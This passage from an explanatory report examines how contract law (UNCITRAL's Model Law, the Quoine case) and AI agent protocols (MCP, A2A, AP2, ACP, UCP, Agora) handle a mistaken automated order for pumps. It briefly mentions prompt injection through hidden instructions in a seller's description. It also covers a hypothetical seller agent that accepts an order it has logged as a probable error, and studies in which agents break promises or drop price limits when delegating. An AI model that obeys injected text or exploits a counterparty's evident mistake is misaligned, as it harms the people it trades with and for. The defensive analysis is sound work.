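| 6 | A contract is not invalid solely because its terms are in computer code or draw on changing data | The price of a pump follows a steel index |
| 7 | An action belongs to the person identified by an agreed procedure, or otherwise to the person who uses the system for that purpose | A buyer's purchasing agent sends an order |
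| 8 (optional) | A party may not rely on certain unexpected actions of the other party's system | A seller knows that an order for 1,000 pumps is a mistake |
| 9 | Duties to disclose information under other laws still apply | National law requires a seller to tell people that they are dealing with a bot |
| 10 | Using an automated system does not excuse a breach of the law or of a contract | A seller's software fails to arrange a delivery |

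These rules remove particular objections to a contract but do not guarantee that it will be enforced. If a faulty data feed raises the price of a pump from $50 to $500, for example, article 6 prevents the buyer from challenging the contract merely because the price came from a feed. Whether the buyer must pay $500 depends on article 8, if the state has enacted it, and on the ordinary law of mistake.

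Article 7 focuses on who uses the system, whereas the 1996 Model Law focused on who programmed it. UNCITRAL made this change because firms increasingly rely on systems that other companies design and operate. If a buyer subscribes to an online purchasing agent, the agent's orders will normally count as the buyer's, not as those of the company that runs the service. In doubtful cases, the guide recommends finding the person with the strongest link to the action. A court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. An action can count as the user's even if the user did not know about it.

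Article 7 also provides that an action belongs to the user even if its outcome was unexpected. This rule determines only whose action it was, so the buyer may still have a defence against the seller or a claim against the company that supplied the agent.

Article 8 provides one such defence. The other party loses the right to rely on an action only if both of these conditions are met:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
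- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

If the buyer proves both, the seller cannot rely on the order to claim that a contract exists. The article covers programming faults, transmission errors, outside interference and unpredictable AI output, so it could also help a buyer in variant A. It does not cover a person's typing errors.

### Why is article 8 optional?

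Delegates disagreed about article 8 when they debated the draft in July 2024. According to UNCITRAL's report, they recalled that Mance's dissent had inspired the article. Some wanted to delete it because they considered it unworkable and feared that it would upset basic principles of contract law. They also said that businesses usually deal with unexpected actions in their own agreements. Others thought that the rule would make the law more certain and build confidence in automated systems. Because various countries did not accept its principle, the delegates made the article optional, and UNCITRAL printed all of it in square brackets.

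Article 8 is also unusual for UNCITRAL, which normally tries to apply the same contract law whatever technology the parties use. A buyer whose clerk writes 1,000 instead of 100 in a letter can rely only on the general law of mistake, while a buyer whose software makes the same error can also use article 8. Supporters can justify this difference by arguing that software errors are harder for users to prevent, but that is truer of an agent whose output varies than of a simple reordering program, and the article covers both.

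The drafters also considered a rule to help courts decide what a party intended or knew when its system acted. An earlier draft pointed to the system's design and operation, much as the Singapore judges had examined why Boonen wrote his program as he did. Delegates removed the provision because it offered guidance instead of a binding rule, and because courts could better identify the relevant facts in each case. They also noted that firms often lack information about systems that others operate. As a result, the Model Law has no rule for determining what a firm knows when it acts through software, even though article 8 depends on what a party knew or should have known.

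UNCITRAL likewise decided against a general duty to disclose information about automated systems, such as who had deployed a system, whether a customer was dealing with one, how it had operated and whether it had malfunctioned. Delegates recalled that UNCITRAL's texts leave such duties to other laws, and a special duty for automated contracts would have given them separate rules. A firm might also be unable to get the information from its service provider. Operating logs could help the buyer prove afterwards why its agent ordered 1,000 pumps, but they would be less useful to a seller deciding whether to accept the order, unless the buyer shared them in advance.

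### Variant C with a regular seller and with a stranger

Suppose the buyer's software orders 1,000 pumps at $50 each, and the seller's software accepts within seconds. A regular seller would have records of 36 monthly orders from this buyer, each for 100 pumps, while a seller who had never dealt with the buyer would have no order history to compare.

| Approach | Regular seller | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
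| *Quoine* majority | The contract probably stands, unless somebody at the seller meant to profit from such mistakes | The contract stands |
| *Quoine* dissent | The buyer may escape if a reasonable seller would have recognised a fundamental mistake | The contract probably stands |
| Article 8 | The seller probably cannot rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it | The seller can probably rely on the order |

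Under the majority's approach, the cause of the error matters. If a reordering program applied its rule correctly to a wrong stock count, the buyer was mistaken about its stock, not about the terms of its order. The contract would normally stand even if the seller knew the count was wrong, although the judges left open whether a court's flexible power might cover such a mistake. The buyer has a better argument if a language model read "100" in an email and wrote "1,000" in the order, because that mistake concerns the quantity itself. But the buyer would still have to prove what the seller's programmer or operator knew, which would be difficult because most people who write software to accept orders for goods in stock don't plan to exploit such errors.

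Under article 8, the regular seller's records help the buyer meet the second condition, but they are not conclusive, because the buyer may have opened a new factory. The article is still easier to satisfy than the test Mance applied. He relied on the fact that B2C2 would have recognised the mistake, and did not decide whether it would be enough that a trader should have recognised it.

A seller with no earlier dealings cannot tell that 1,000 pumps is too many for this buyer, but it could recognise an absurd price. Such a price made the mistake in *Quoine* obvious even between traders who had never dealt with each other. If the buyer's software had offered 250 times the normal price, or $12,500 a pump, any pump seller should have suspected an error.

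The first condition of article 8 may be harder for buyers to meet than it looks. The drafters described an unexpected action as one that, had the party known of it in advance, would have led it to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. An order for ten times too many pumps would qualify. But the buyer must also show that it could not reasonably have expected the order. If the agent's supplier had warned that the agent sometimes gets quantities wrong, the seller could argue that the buyer should have expected such errors. The guide treats information about the system as relevant, but not necessarily decisive if the user could not readily understand it. On this reasoning, a firm whose agent is known to be unreliable gets less protection than one whose agent fails for the first time.

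Article 8 could also let the buyer wait to see how pump prices move before deciding whether to call the order a mistake, because its wording stops only "the other party" from relying on the mistaken order. Unlike the Convention's rule on typing errors, Article 8 does not require prompt notice. A court could use the Model Law's reference to good faith to stop such a buyer, but an express deadline would be clearer.

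Sellers can avoid these problems by contract, because article 8 applies unless the parties agree otherwise. UNCITRAL regards a trading platform's rules as one way for its users to agree on risks, so a court might treat Quoine's statement that filled orders were irreversible as such an agreement. The rule that Mance's dissent inspired might then not have changed the result in *Quoine*.

### What can a firm know when only its software handles the order?

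If no employee of the regular seller looks at the order, nobody there actually knows it is unusual. The buyer must then show that the seller should have known. UNCITRAL explains this as what a reasonable person in the seller's situation would have known, but there are at least two ways to describe that situation.

One reading is that of a person who has the order and all the seller's records on the desk and would immediately notice the jump from 100 to 1,000 pumps. This reading protects the buyer well, but it could be hard on a seller whose old orders are in an archive its sales software cannot search.

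The other perspective is that of a person deciding how to set up the seller's software. A court would then ask whether a reasonable seller would have programmed the software to compare the order with past ones. The answer could depend on the size of the business, the cost of the check and what other sellers do. This reading fits automated trade better, because a firm can improve its software in advance but cannot have someone study each order in the second before its system accepts it. It also means a seller gains nothing by leaving out a check that most of its competitors use.

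Delegates in the 2024 debate recognised that the parties' expectations were hard to establish when two machines deal with each other. They broadly supported an objective test but did not choose between these readings. Mance's approach is close to the first, since he would judge a trade as if a reasonable person had known all the circumstances, even if both computers acted in the middle of the night.

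Suppose the seller's agent uses a language model and writes in its log that 1,000 pumps is probably a typing error, then accepts the order anyway. No employee reads the log until the dispute reaches court. The buyer could argue that the seller knew of the mistake, but article 7, which attributes a system's actions to its user, does not cover knowledge. Even if a court rejects that argument, the log is strong evidence that the seller had enough information to recognise the error, so the buyer may still win by arguing that the seller should have known.

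If courts expect reasonable sellers to check for unusual orders, a seller would be unwise to avoid keeping records that could show what it knew, though it may be tempted to, as with typing errors. It would do better to have the software hold an unusual order until a person at the buyer's firm confirms it. If the buyer's agent answers instead, it may go back to the email it misread, make the same error again and confirm 1,000 pumps within a second.

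## Which of these questions do current AI agent protocols answer?

Current AI agent protocols specify how agents format requests and track their progress, and one can record exactly what a user authorised an agent to buy. None specifies who bears the loss from a mistaken order. Limits signed by the user can stop an agent from ordering 1,000 pumps when the user approved 100, but they don't help if the user approved 1,000 by mistake.

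### Five protocols in use

Two of the main protocols are general-purpose. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and its latest version dates from 28 July 2026. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents describe themselves, exchange messages and track tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A reached version 1.0, its first stable specification, in March 2026.

The other three deal with purchases. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), now at version 0.2, records what a user allowed an agent to buy and pay. It is a security layer, so it needs another protocol for catalogues and checkouts. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) supplies these, and Shopify already documents the August 2026 version. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) has a similar scope. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* names Stripe, OpenAI and Meta as the protocol's creators.

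IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, which shared the abbreviation ACP, merged into A2A in August 2025. Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body for authentication, which is using it as a basis for its own specifications.

### Ordering through an MCP tool

Suppose the seller runs an MCP server with a tool called `create_order`. The buyer's agent sends a request with the method `tools/call`, the tool's name and its arguments, such as part P-7 and a quantity of 100. The reply repeats the request's `id`, so the agent can match the two. Each tool has a schema that lists its arguments and their types. If the seller sets a maximum quantity of 300 in the schema, its server can reject an order for 1,000 without judging whether the order is reasonable.

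Under MCP, the seller decides what a tool call does. `create_order` might place an order, reserve stock or save a draft, and the agent has only the tool's name and description to judge from.

The July version also removed sessions. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. In a purchase, one call might return the handle `draft-88` and a second might send it back to confirm that draft. An agent with two drafts open could confirm the wrong one, and the request would still be valid.

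Clients "SHOULD" identify themselves on each request, which means identification is recommended but not required. The identification describes the client's software, so the seller can't tell from it which firm will pay.

### How an A2A agent describes itself

An A2A agent publishes an agent card, a file that tells other agents what it does and how to reach it. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists the fields. The pump seller's card could include these:

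| Field | Required? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Yes | "Pump Sales Agent", which sells industrial pumps |
| `supported_interfaces` | Yes | A web address, with the version of A2A it uses |
| `capabilities` | Yes | Supports the AP2 extension |
| `skills` | Yes | "Quote and sell pumps", with a description and keywords |
| `security_requirements` | No | How a client must authenticate itself |
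| `provider` | No | SellerCo and its website |
| `signatures` | No | A digital signature over the card |

The card must name the agent, but it doesn't have to name the firm behind it. Even if the seller fills in `provider`, the field holds only an organisation's name and web address, which may not be enough to identify the company a buyer would have to sue.

Skills describe in ordinary language the tasks an agent is "likely to succeed at". A buyer's agent can use them to choose whom to contact, but a skill called "Quote and sell pumps" is not an offer to sell pumps. The seller can add stricter rules through extensions. If it marks the AP2 extension as required, a client must understand and follow AP2 to deal with the seller's agent.

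A signature on the card lets the buyer's agent check that nobody has changed the card since the key holder signed it. The buyer still has to find out whose key it is and whether the card is true, because a dishonest seller can sign a false card.

### From "submitted" to "completed"

An A2A message needs only an identifier, a role that shows whether the client or the server sent it, and some content. The content can be text, a file, a web address or structured data, so "Please send 100 P-7 pumps at $50 each" and an EDI purchase order attached as a file are both valid content.

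FIPA ACL required only one field in each message, the type of communicative act. A2A has no such field, so the seller's agent must work out from the content whether the buyer is asking about pumps or ordering them.

If the request takes time, the seller's agent can create a task, and the buyer's agent can follow it through a fixed set of states. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines them for A2A, and the pump order might use them as follows:

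| State | Is it final? | What it could mean for the pump order |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | No | The seller's agent has acknowledged the request |
| Working | No | The agent is checking stock |
| Input required | No | The agent asks whether 1,000 pumps is correct |
| Authentication required | No | The agent needs proof of the buyer's identity or access |
| Completed | Yes | The task has finished successfully |
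| Failed | Yes | The task has ended with an error |
| Cancelled | Yes | The task stopped before it was complete |
| Rejected | Yes | The agent has declined the task |

The A2A task state "submitted" resembles an EDI functional acknowledgement. No task state means that the seller has accepted an offer, though the seller's agent can say so in a message or in the task's output, which A2A calls an artifact.

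"Completed" can also be misread. The seller's agent may consider its task finished once it has booked the order, while the buyer's agent takes the same state to mean that the pumps have arrived. This can happen even when both agents' developers follow the specification.

The seller reports these states itself. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the term "opaque execution" for agents working together without sharing their plans or how their tools work. This approach avoids FIPA's problem with beliefs because no definition depends on what an agent thinks. But a buyer that sees the state "working" cannot tell whether anyone is packing pumps.

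The buyer's agent can call `CancelTask` while a task is in progress. A2A has no operation for reversing a completed task, so returning the pumps would take a new request, which the seller's agent could reject.

### AP2's signed mandates

AP2 addresses the narrower problem of how a seller can know that a person allowed an agent to make a particular purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text take control of an agent. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires ordinary, predictable code to do the checking.

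The central document is a mandate, a signed record of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle the payment. An open mandate of either kind sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed one approves one specific purchase.

If the clerk wants the agent to buy 100 pumps without further supervision, the purchase goes through these steps:

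1. The buyer's agent drafts an open checkout mandate for 100 P-7 pumps from named sellers, and an open payment mandate for at most $5,000.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control, shows both drafts to the clerk. When the clerk approves them, they are signed and returned to the agent.
3. The agent assembles an order with the seller, which signs a checkout listing 100 pumps at $50 each.
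4. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its text. If anyone changes the quantity, the hash no longer matches.
5. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token.
6. The seller checks the checkout mandates and takes the payment. The seller and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

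AP2 also has a mode for users who are present. In this mode, the clerk sees and approves the final checkout, so the agent needs no open mandate.

In step 6, the seller's program checks that the checkout quantity exactly matches the open mandate, as AP2 requires. If the mandate lists 100 pumps, a checkout for 1,000 fails because 900 pumps are left unmatched, and a checkout for 90 fails because 10 are. The agent cannot avoid this check by hiding the quantity from the seller, though AP2 lets it withhold some other details for privacy.

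The payment limit gives the buyer a second check, made by firms that don't profit from selling more pumps. But AP2's documentation could lead a program to misread the limit. It defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, so $5,000 is `500000`, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of `100.50`, which looks like dollars. A checking program that followed the example would read `500000` as $500,000 and let a $50,000 order through.

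AP2 also makes limits optional. A user can sign an open mandate that restricts neither quantity nor price, and the signature is still valid.

### What a signature proves

| What is signed | Who signs it | What the signature supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The seller | The seller offered these goods at this price | Whether the seller has the pumps |
| Open mandate | The user's credential or the agent's provider | Someone approved these limits | Whether that person read them and could buy for the firm |
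| Closed mandate | In autonomous mode, the agent | The agent's key approved this checkout | Whether the agent chose well |
| Receipt | The seller or its payment processor | The signer accepted or rejected this mandate | Whether the pumps will arrive |

Who signs an open mandate matters in a dispute. Under one of AP2's two models, the user signs with their own credential. Under the other, the company that provides the agent signs after asking the user for consent. The seller then relies on the provider's statement that the clerk approved the purchase, so the strength of the evidence depends on the provider's system.

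The mandates also have no field for the buyer's firm. A payment mandate identifies the card or account that will pay, but a clerk may hold a company card without having authority to spend $50,000. Whether the clerk has that authority is still a matter of agency law.

AP2's signed mandates protect against errors the agent makes after the user signs. The documentation describes this as protection against "hallucination" (output that an AI model has made up), but the agent also drafts the mandate and can make errors there. If it misreads 100 as 1,000 in an email and the clerk approves the draft without reading it, the signed mandate becomes evidence against the buyer, even though the agent made the mistake.

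AP2's designers say they aim to give payment networks evidence to use in applying their own liability rules. They don't claim to have settled who pays in such a case, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves dispute resolution outside its scope.

### Limits in the checkout protocols

Through ACP, an agent can create, update and complete a checkout session with a seller, so it can correct a quantity before completing the purchase. OpenAI's *Key concepts* explains that OpenAI prepares a one-time payment request with a maximum charge and an expiry, both based on what the user selected in ChatGPT. The seller's payment provider then returns a token for that payment.

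A charge of $50,000 should therefore fail if the user selected 100 pumps, but the maximum will be higher if the user selected 1,000 by mistake. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* adds that OpenAI is not the "merchant of record", the business that sells to the customer. A buyer who wants to return the pumps must normally deal with the seller.

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) can carry AP2's mandates inside its own messages. According to its documentation, the seller signs the checkout, and the buyer's platform then signs a mandate that contains both the checkout and the seller's signature. Neither side can later change the agreed quantity without invalidating a signature.

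This protection applies only when both sides use the AP2 extension. Shopify, which offers UCP checkouts through MCP, lets platforms sign their requests but also accepts bearer tokens, secret strings that work for anyone who holds them. An outsider who stole a token could send requests as the buyer's platform.

### The six questions side by side

| Question | MCP | A2A | AP2 | ACP and UCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
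| Format | Fixed request form: `method`, `params` | Any text or data in `parts` | Exact schema named in `vct` | ACP checkout session; UCP checkout in `structuredContent` |
| Meaning | The seller defines the tool in `params.name` | No field for the type of act; `skills` only describe | Purchase terms in `checkout_jwt`, limits in `constraints` | ACP's create, update and complete steps; UCP's `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout` |
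| Receipt | Reply with the same `id` | `TASK_STATE_SUBMITTED` | Signed receipt whose `reference` identifies the mandate | UCP over MCP: reply with the same `id` |
| Identity and attribution | Client details in `_meta`, recommended | `provider` and `signatures`, both optional | Agent's key in `cnf`; no field for the buyer's firm | ACP's merchant of record; UCP's `ucp-agent.profile` |
| Error and reversal | Depends on the tools in `tools/list` | `TASK_STATE_FAILED`; `CancelTask` before the end | Codes in `error`; no refund message | ACP: update the session before completing it |
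| Enforcement | The server can refuse a `tools/call` | `TASK_STATE_REJECTED` | Seller and payment firms must check `constraints` | ACP's maximum charge; UCP's `ap2.checkout_mandate` |

The first three rows are the fullest, as they were for EDI formats and FIPA ACL. AP2 goes further than either on identity because it ties an agent's key to limits that someone approved. The enforcement mechanisms all work by refusing a request or a payment, so none of them makes anyone bear the cost of 900 unwanted pumps once the seller has accepted the order and taken the money.

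### Sending the pump order

Suppose the buyer's agent finds the seller's agent card and orders through A2A. The table compares A2A with and without AP2. Except where noted, the clerk has signed limits of 100 pumps and $5,000.

| How the figure became 1,000 | A2A alone | With AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: something changed it in transit | Missed, unless a reply repeats the quantity and the buyer's agent compares it | Caught when the seller checks the mandate |
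| B: the clerk typed 1,000 into the seller's web form | Not used, because no buyer's agent takes part | Shown to the clerk if the seller asks for a mandate; recorded if the clerk approves it |
| C: the agent misread 100 after the clerk signed | Recorded as an order for 1,000 | Caught by the limits on quantity and payment |
| C: the agent misread 100 before the clerk signed | Recorded as an order for 1,000 | Shown to the clerk; recorded as authorised if the clerk approves it |

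In variant A, A2A relies on the encrypted web connection to protect the message. That works between two computers, but the message has no signature field. If the order passes through a third agent that rewrites it, the seller cannot tell from the message that the original figure was 100. AP2 solves this because its mandate keeps the quantity the clerk approved.

In variant B, an AP2 approval screen gives the clerk another chance to notice the extra zero. If the clerk misses it, the seller has a stronger case than without the screen. The seller has offered a chance to correct the error, which would normally defeat a claim under article 14 of the 2005 Convention, and holds a signed record of an order for 1,000.

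AP2 is strongest in variant C when a person knows the right quantity in advance. A firm may instead want its purchasing agent to decide how many pumps to order each month. AP2's standard quantity limit doesn't suit that firm, because it fixes an exact number rather than a range. The firm could rely on payment limits, but it would have to choose them carefully. A yearly budget of $60,000, enough for 100 pumps a month, would let the agent spend $50,000 on 1,000 pumps in January. Adding a $5,000 limit on each payment would prevent that order.

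The firm could also define a new limit, such as "between 50 and 300 pumps". AP2 allows this, but a seller must reject any mandate containing a limit its software doesn't recognise. The buyer and seller would therefore have to agree on the new limit before trading, much as EDI partners did.

### Compared with EDI's receipts, logs and void orders

AP2's receipt is more informative than EDI's functional acknowledgement, which doesn't show the quantity. An AP2 receipt contains a hash of the closed mandate, which contains a hash of the seller's checkout, so a receipt for 1,000 pumps cannot match a mandate for 100. A successful checkout receipt can also include an order number, so it combines the acknowledgement and the business acceptance that EDI kept in separate documents.

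But AP2 sets no deadline for the receipt. To prevent double purchases, an agent may not present another open mandate until it receives a receipt rejecting the previous one. If the receipt gets lost, the buyer's agent doesn't know whether it has bought 100 pumps and isn't allowed to try again, so the factory could end up with none.

The European model agreement for EDI let a buyer in this position notify the seller and treat the order as void. AP2 has no message for voiding an order. It recommends that open mandates expire as soon as practical, but a mandate's expiry doesn't show whether the seller had already accepted the order.

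The rules on records are also weaker than those in the European agreement. AP2 explains how to verify mandates and receipts in a dispute, but doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how one side can obtain the other's copies. In A2A, the buyer's agent can request a task's message history, but the seller's server may return only part of it. A prudent buyer would keep its own copies of all these records, as EDI partners had to.

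### Announced support and measured use

MCP has the best evidence of wide use. In its July release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reports close to 500 million downloads a month of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million, four times the number at the start of the year. These figures show heavy developer activity, but they don't count firms or orders, and one company's automated systems may download the same kit thousands of times.

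A2A has much more announced support than visible public use. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that the major cloud platforms include it and that companies use it in production. But *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) describes building a directory of agent cards and finding that most published cards did not follow the protocol. Version changes may explain some of the mismatch, because the card's standard address changed in July 2025 and version 1.0 changed its structure. Lumar's *A2A agent card* reports that Lumar could not verify any public website as publishing a card, although its logs show agents looking for the file.

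Neither result rules out heavy use inside companies, where outsiders cannot see the cards. UDDI also lasted longer inside companies than in public.

The developers of A2A suggest two ways to find a stranger's agent. A client can look for the card at a standard address on the seller's website or search a maintained directory. The first method improves on UDDI, where anyone could publish an entry, because only someone with control of the seller's website can put a card there, but it works only if the buyer already knows the website. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft standard that would let a website list all its MCP servers and A2A agents in one file, with information that helps others verify them. Directories could collect these files, but someone would still have to decide which sellers to trust.

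Public evidence on purchases is weaker still. The first prominent use of ACP was ChatGPT's Instant Checkout. Eco, which sells payment services, reports that OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026 after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had launched with it. ACP itself continued, and Eco dates its latest stable version to 17 April 2026. Shopify's documentation shows that developers can build UCP checkouts for its merchants' shops, but not how many orders agents place there. AP2's sample programs simulate payment providers and move no real money, so they show that the mandates work in a demonstration, not that sellers rely on them.

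## Do agents that understand ordinary language still need agreed meanings?

Agents built on language models don't need most of the shared vocabularies that FIPA ACL required, because they can interpret free text or agree on a format as they go. When money depends on an exchange, they still need an explicit record of who has promised what. In experiments, agents that used language well have broken promises, accepted poor offers and filed records that contradicted each other. A message standard could prevent some of these failures, but it can do little to prevent those caused by bad judgement.

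### "The 20th works"

Suppose the buyer's agent writes, "We could take 100 pumps at $50 if they arrive by the 20th," and the seller's agent answers, "The 20th works." A language model can understand both sentences without an ontology. But the answer could mean that the seller has accepted an order, or only that it has a lorry free that day. If the price rises to $60 the next morning, the seller will have a financial reason to claim the second meaning.

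According to *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), a protocol specifies the format, sequence and meaning of messages. Language models have clearly made format less of a problem, but people disagree about how far they also handle sequence and meaning.

Marro, a researcher at Oxford, argued on a web-standards mailing list in July 2025 that languages based on ontologies do not suit general-purpose agents that communicate in natural language. An agent using FIPA ACL could only reply `not-understood` to an unfamiliar term, whereas a language model can usually work out what it means from context, or ask. On this view, pump makers no longer have to spend years agreeing on how to describe a pump before their agents can trade.

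Three days later, Chopra wrote to the same list that he also considered FIPA ACL unsuitable, but wanted to replace it with protocols that formally define the meaning of an interaction. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) repeats the old objection that agents' internal states are hidden. This applies to language models too, because the buyer cannot look inside the seller's model to find out what "works" was supposed to mean.

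Supporters of free text reasonably answer that people often make binding contracts by email, and courts interpret them. A careful agent could also ask, "Is that an acceptance?" But a lawsuit over $5,000 of pumps may cost more than the pumps, and the question helps only if the agent thinks to ask it.

### How Agora lets agents write their own formats

The most developed proposal for agents that agree on formats as they go is Agora, described by Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*. It is designed to reconcile versatility (agents can discuss anything), efficiency (low cost) and portability (little work for programmers). Free text is versatile and portable but expensive, because a language model has to read and write every message. Agora's agents therefore use free text for rare exchanges and switch to a fixed format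 for frequent ones.

In one demonstration, an agent called Alice handled bookings for a London tour company and needed forecasts from a weather agent called Bob:

1. Alice asked for a forecast in ordinary English, and Bob replied in English. Both used a language model.
2. As such requests added up, Alice checked whether Bob already supported a suitable format. He didn't, so the two negotiated one. Alice would send a place and a date, and Bob would return the temperature in degrees Celsius, the rainfall in millimetres and one of four weather conditions.
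3. They recorded this in a protocol document, a plain-text description with everything another agent needs to use the format. A hash of the text serves as its name, so no central body has to assign one.
4. Each agent wrote a short program to handle its side of the exchange.
5. From then on, Alice sent the hash with each request, and Bob's program answered without calling the language model. If a program failed, the agents could return to English.

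The negotiation and programming cost $0.043, and an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average, so the format paid for itself by the third request. In a larger test, 85 assistant agents sent 1,000 requests to 15 agents that offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food delivery. The agents ran on three different language models and could share their protocol documents. The test cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone.

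That saves nearly three cents per request, which matters to a firm whose agents check stock levels a million times a year. It is too little to change how anyone orders $5,000 worth of pumps. For large orders, the better argument for a fixed format is that someone can check the order afterwards.

Agora's hashes only partly help with that. A matching hash proves that two agents refer to the same text, but they may still understand it differently. If the document asks for a "quantity" without giving a unit, the buyer's program may send 100, meaning single pumps, while the seller's program reads it as 100 crates. Alice and Bob avoided this problem by specifying Celsius and millimetres. The agents have in effect drafted the technical annex of a trading-partner agreement, and it can have the same gaps as one written by people.

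Agora seems to have attracted more interest from researchers than from firms. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) used its three-way trade-off to describe the field, and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) compared Agora with three other protocols, MCP, A2A and ANP. Four of Agora's designers also helped write *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), which takes a position between the two camps.

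La Malfa and colleagues criticise developers for treating natural language as the standard medium between agents. A sentence such as "a car is coming" can be a piece of information or a warning, and failures caused by such ambiguity are hard to trace. They recommend structured messages, with types like those of KQML and FIPA ACL, for anything a routine can handle, and favour natural language for first contact and dealing with errors. They also discuss the opposing view that natural language is sufficient, citing methods that cut the text agents exchange, in one case by 28 to 73%, but object that these methods have to be retuned for each task. A more basic objection is that a shorter conversation can be just as ambiguous.

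### A checkout with its rules written down

Chopra and Singh's group has tested its approach on a current commercial protocol. Christie, Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Strabo*, rewrote the checkout part of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in Langshaw, a declarative language. "Declarative" means that the designer states which actions are allowed and what each one depends on, instead of writing out a fixed script. For the pump order, their rules would include these:

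- Only the buyer's side may set the goods and quantity, and only the seller's side may set the totals.
- Nobody can change a value within a checkout once it is set. To correct 1,000 pumps to 100, the buyer's agent cancels the checkout and creates a new one.
- The buyer's agent can complete a checkout only after the seller's agent has confirmed that it exists.
- A checkout cannot both succeed and fail.

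Writing the rules down exposed assumptions that UCP leaves unstated. One is that the buyer's agent waits for a reply to each request before it sends the next. Suppose the agent enters 1,000 pumps by mistake, sends an update changing the quantity to 100, and immediately sends the instruction to complete the purchase. If the network delays the update, the seller may process the completion first and sell the buyer 1,000 pumps, even though the buyer's agent had already sent the correction and both agents understood every message.

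Repeated requests can also cause trouble. UCP requires each request to carry a key so that the seller's system can recognise duplicates, but Christie and colleagues found that Google's sample agent generates a new random key for each request. The key still works if the network repeats a message. But if the agent itself tries again after getting no reply, it sends a different key, and the seller could treat the second attempt as a second order.

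Their buyer's agent completed checkouts with Google's reference server. The agent took 97 lines of code, compared with 915 for Google's sample, although a program that translated between the two systems took another 163. This was a feasibility test by the language's own designers, and it covered only the checkout. The rewritten version has its own weakness, because a seller that receives a cancellation cannot tell whether the buyer has left or is about to send a corrected order. The checkout rules also do not settle what the seller owes if the pumps never arrive.

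Such rules need not replace conversation. The tools used in *Strabo* determine which actions are currently allowed, and in principle a language model could choose among them. *GenCoord* (2026) describes another mixed design, for agents that divide physical tasks between them. The agents explain their plans in ordinary language, but they put the exact proposal inside a `COMMIT` marker and accept it with an `ACCEPT_COMMIT` marker that refers back to it. With these markers, "The 20th works" would be part of the discussion, and the seller would accept the order only by sending an `ACCEPT_COMMIT` for 100 pumps at $50.

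### What goes wrong when agents deal with each other

Experiments in 2025 and 2026 produced four kinds of failure, which a message standard can address to different degrees:

| Failure | Example | What a message standard could do |
|---|---|---|
| Misread message | The seller takes an enquiry for an order | Prevent much of it, with explicit acts, quantities and units |
| Broken commitment | The seller promises delivery by the 20th and does nothing | Make the breach visible, and reject some promises that nothing supports |
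| Bad judgement | The buyer accepts the first offer without waiting for a cheaper one | Little, except by imposing deadlines and limits |
| Manipulation | The seller's description contains a hidden instruction to buy | Expose some false claims, but not control how a model reacts to text |

Cemri and colleagues produced the best-known count of failures in 2025, using agents that worked in teams for a single user. They annotated 1,642 runs of seven software frameworks and, according to *ToMAS* (2026), traced most failures to faulty specifications and poor coordination rather than weak models. La Malfa and colleagues cite a figure of 37% for coordination failures between agents. According to *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), that category also includes agents that restart a conversation, drift off the task or ignore what another agent has told them, so misread messages must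 account for less than 37%.

Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), expected that better models alone would not remove all these failures. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, supports them. It examined more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent acted for a different person or organisation and had its own documents, passwords and instructions. The scenarios ranged from joint legal work to contract negotiations between buyers and sellers.

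Several of the paper's 20 failure types resemble problems that EDI partners had tried to prevent. When agents handed a task to another agent, they sometimes dropped or altered a price ceiling or an approval requirement. Lead agents submitted their final work before hearing back from the agents they had contacted. In a computer-security scenario, an agent named the right machine in its text but entered a different one in the field that counted. Some agents avoided such mismatches by confirming the exact terms before filing them, much as an EDI buyer compares the seller's 855 with its own order.

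A message standard could make that comparison compulsory and require price limits to travel unchanged from agent to agent, but it would not make the contents true. In all these runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim against a source. A buyer's agent that believes the sentence "we have 100 pumps in stock" will probably also believe a field containing the number 100. Agents also tended to contact others only when the wording of their task prompted them to, which is a reason to doubt that they will reliably ask whether "The 20th works" is an acceptance. The study looked for types of failure, so it doesn't show how common each would be in ordinary trade.

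### Promises that nobody will keep

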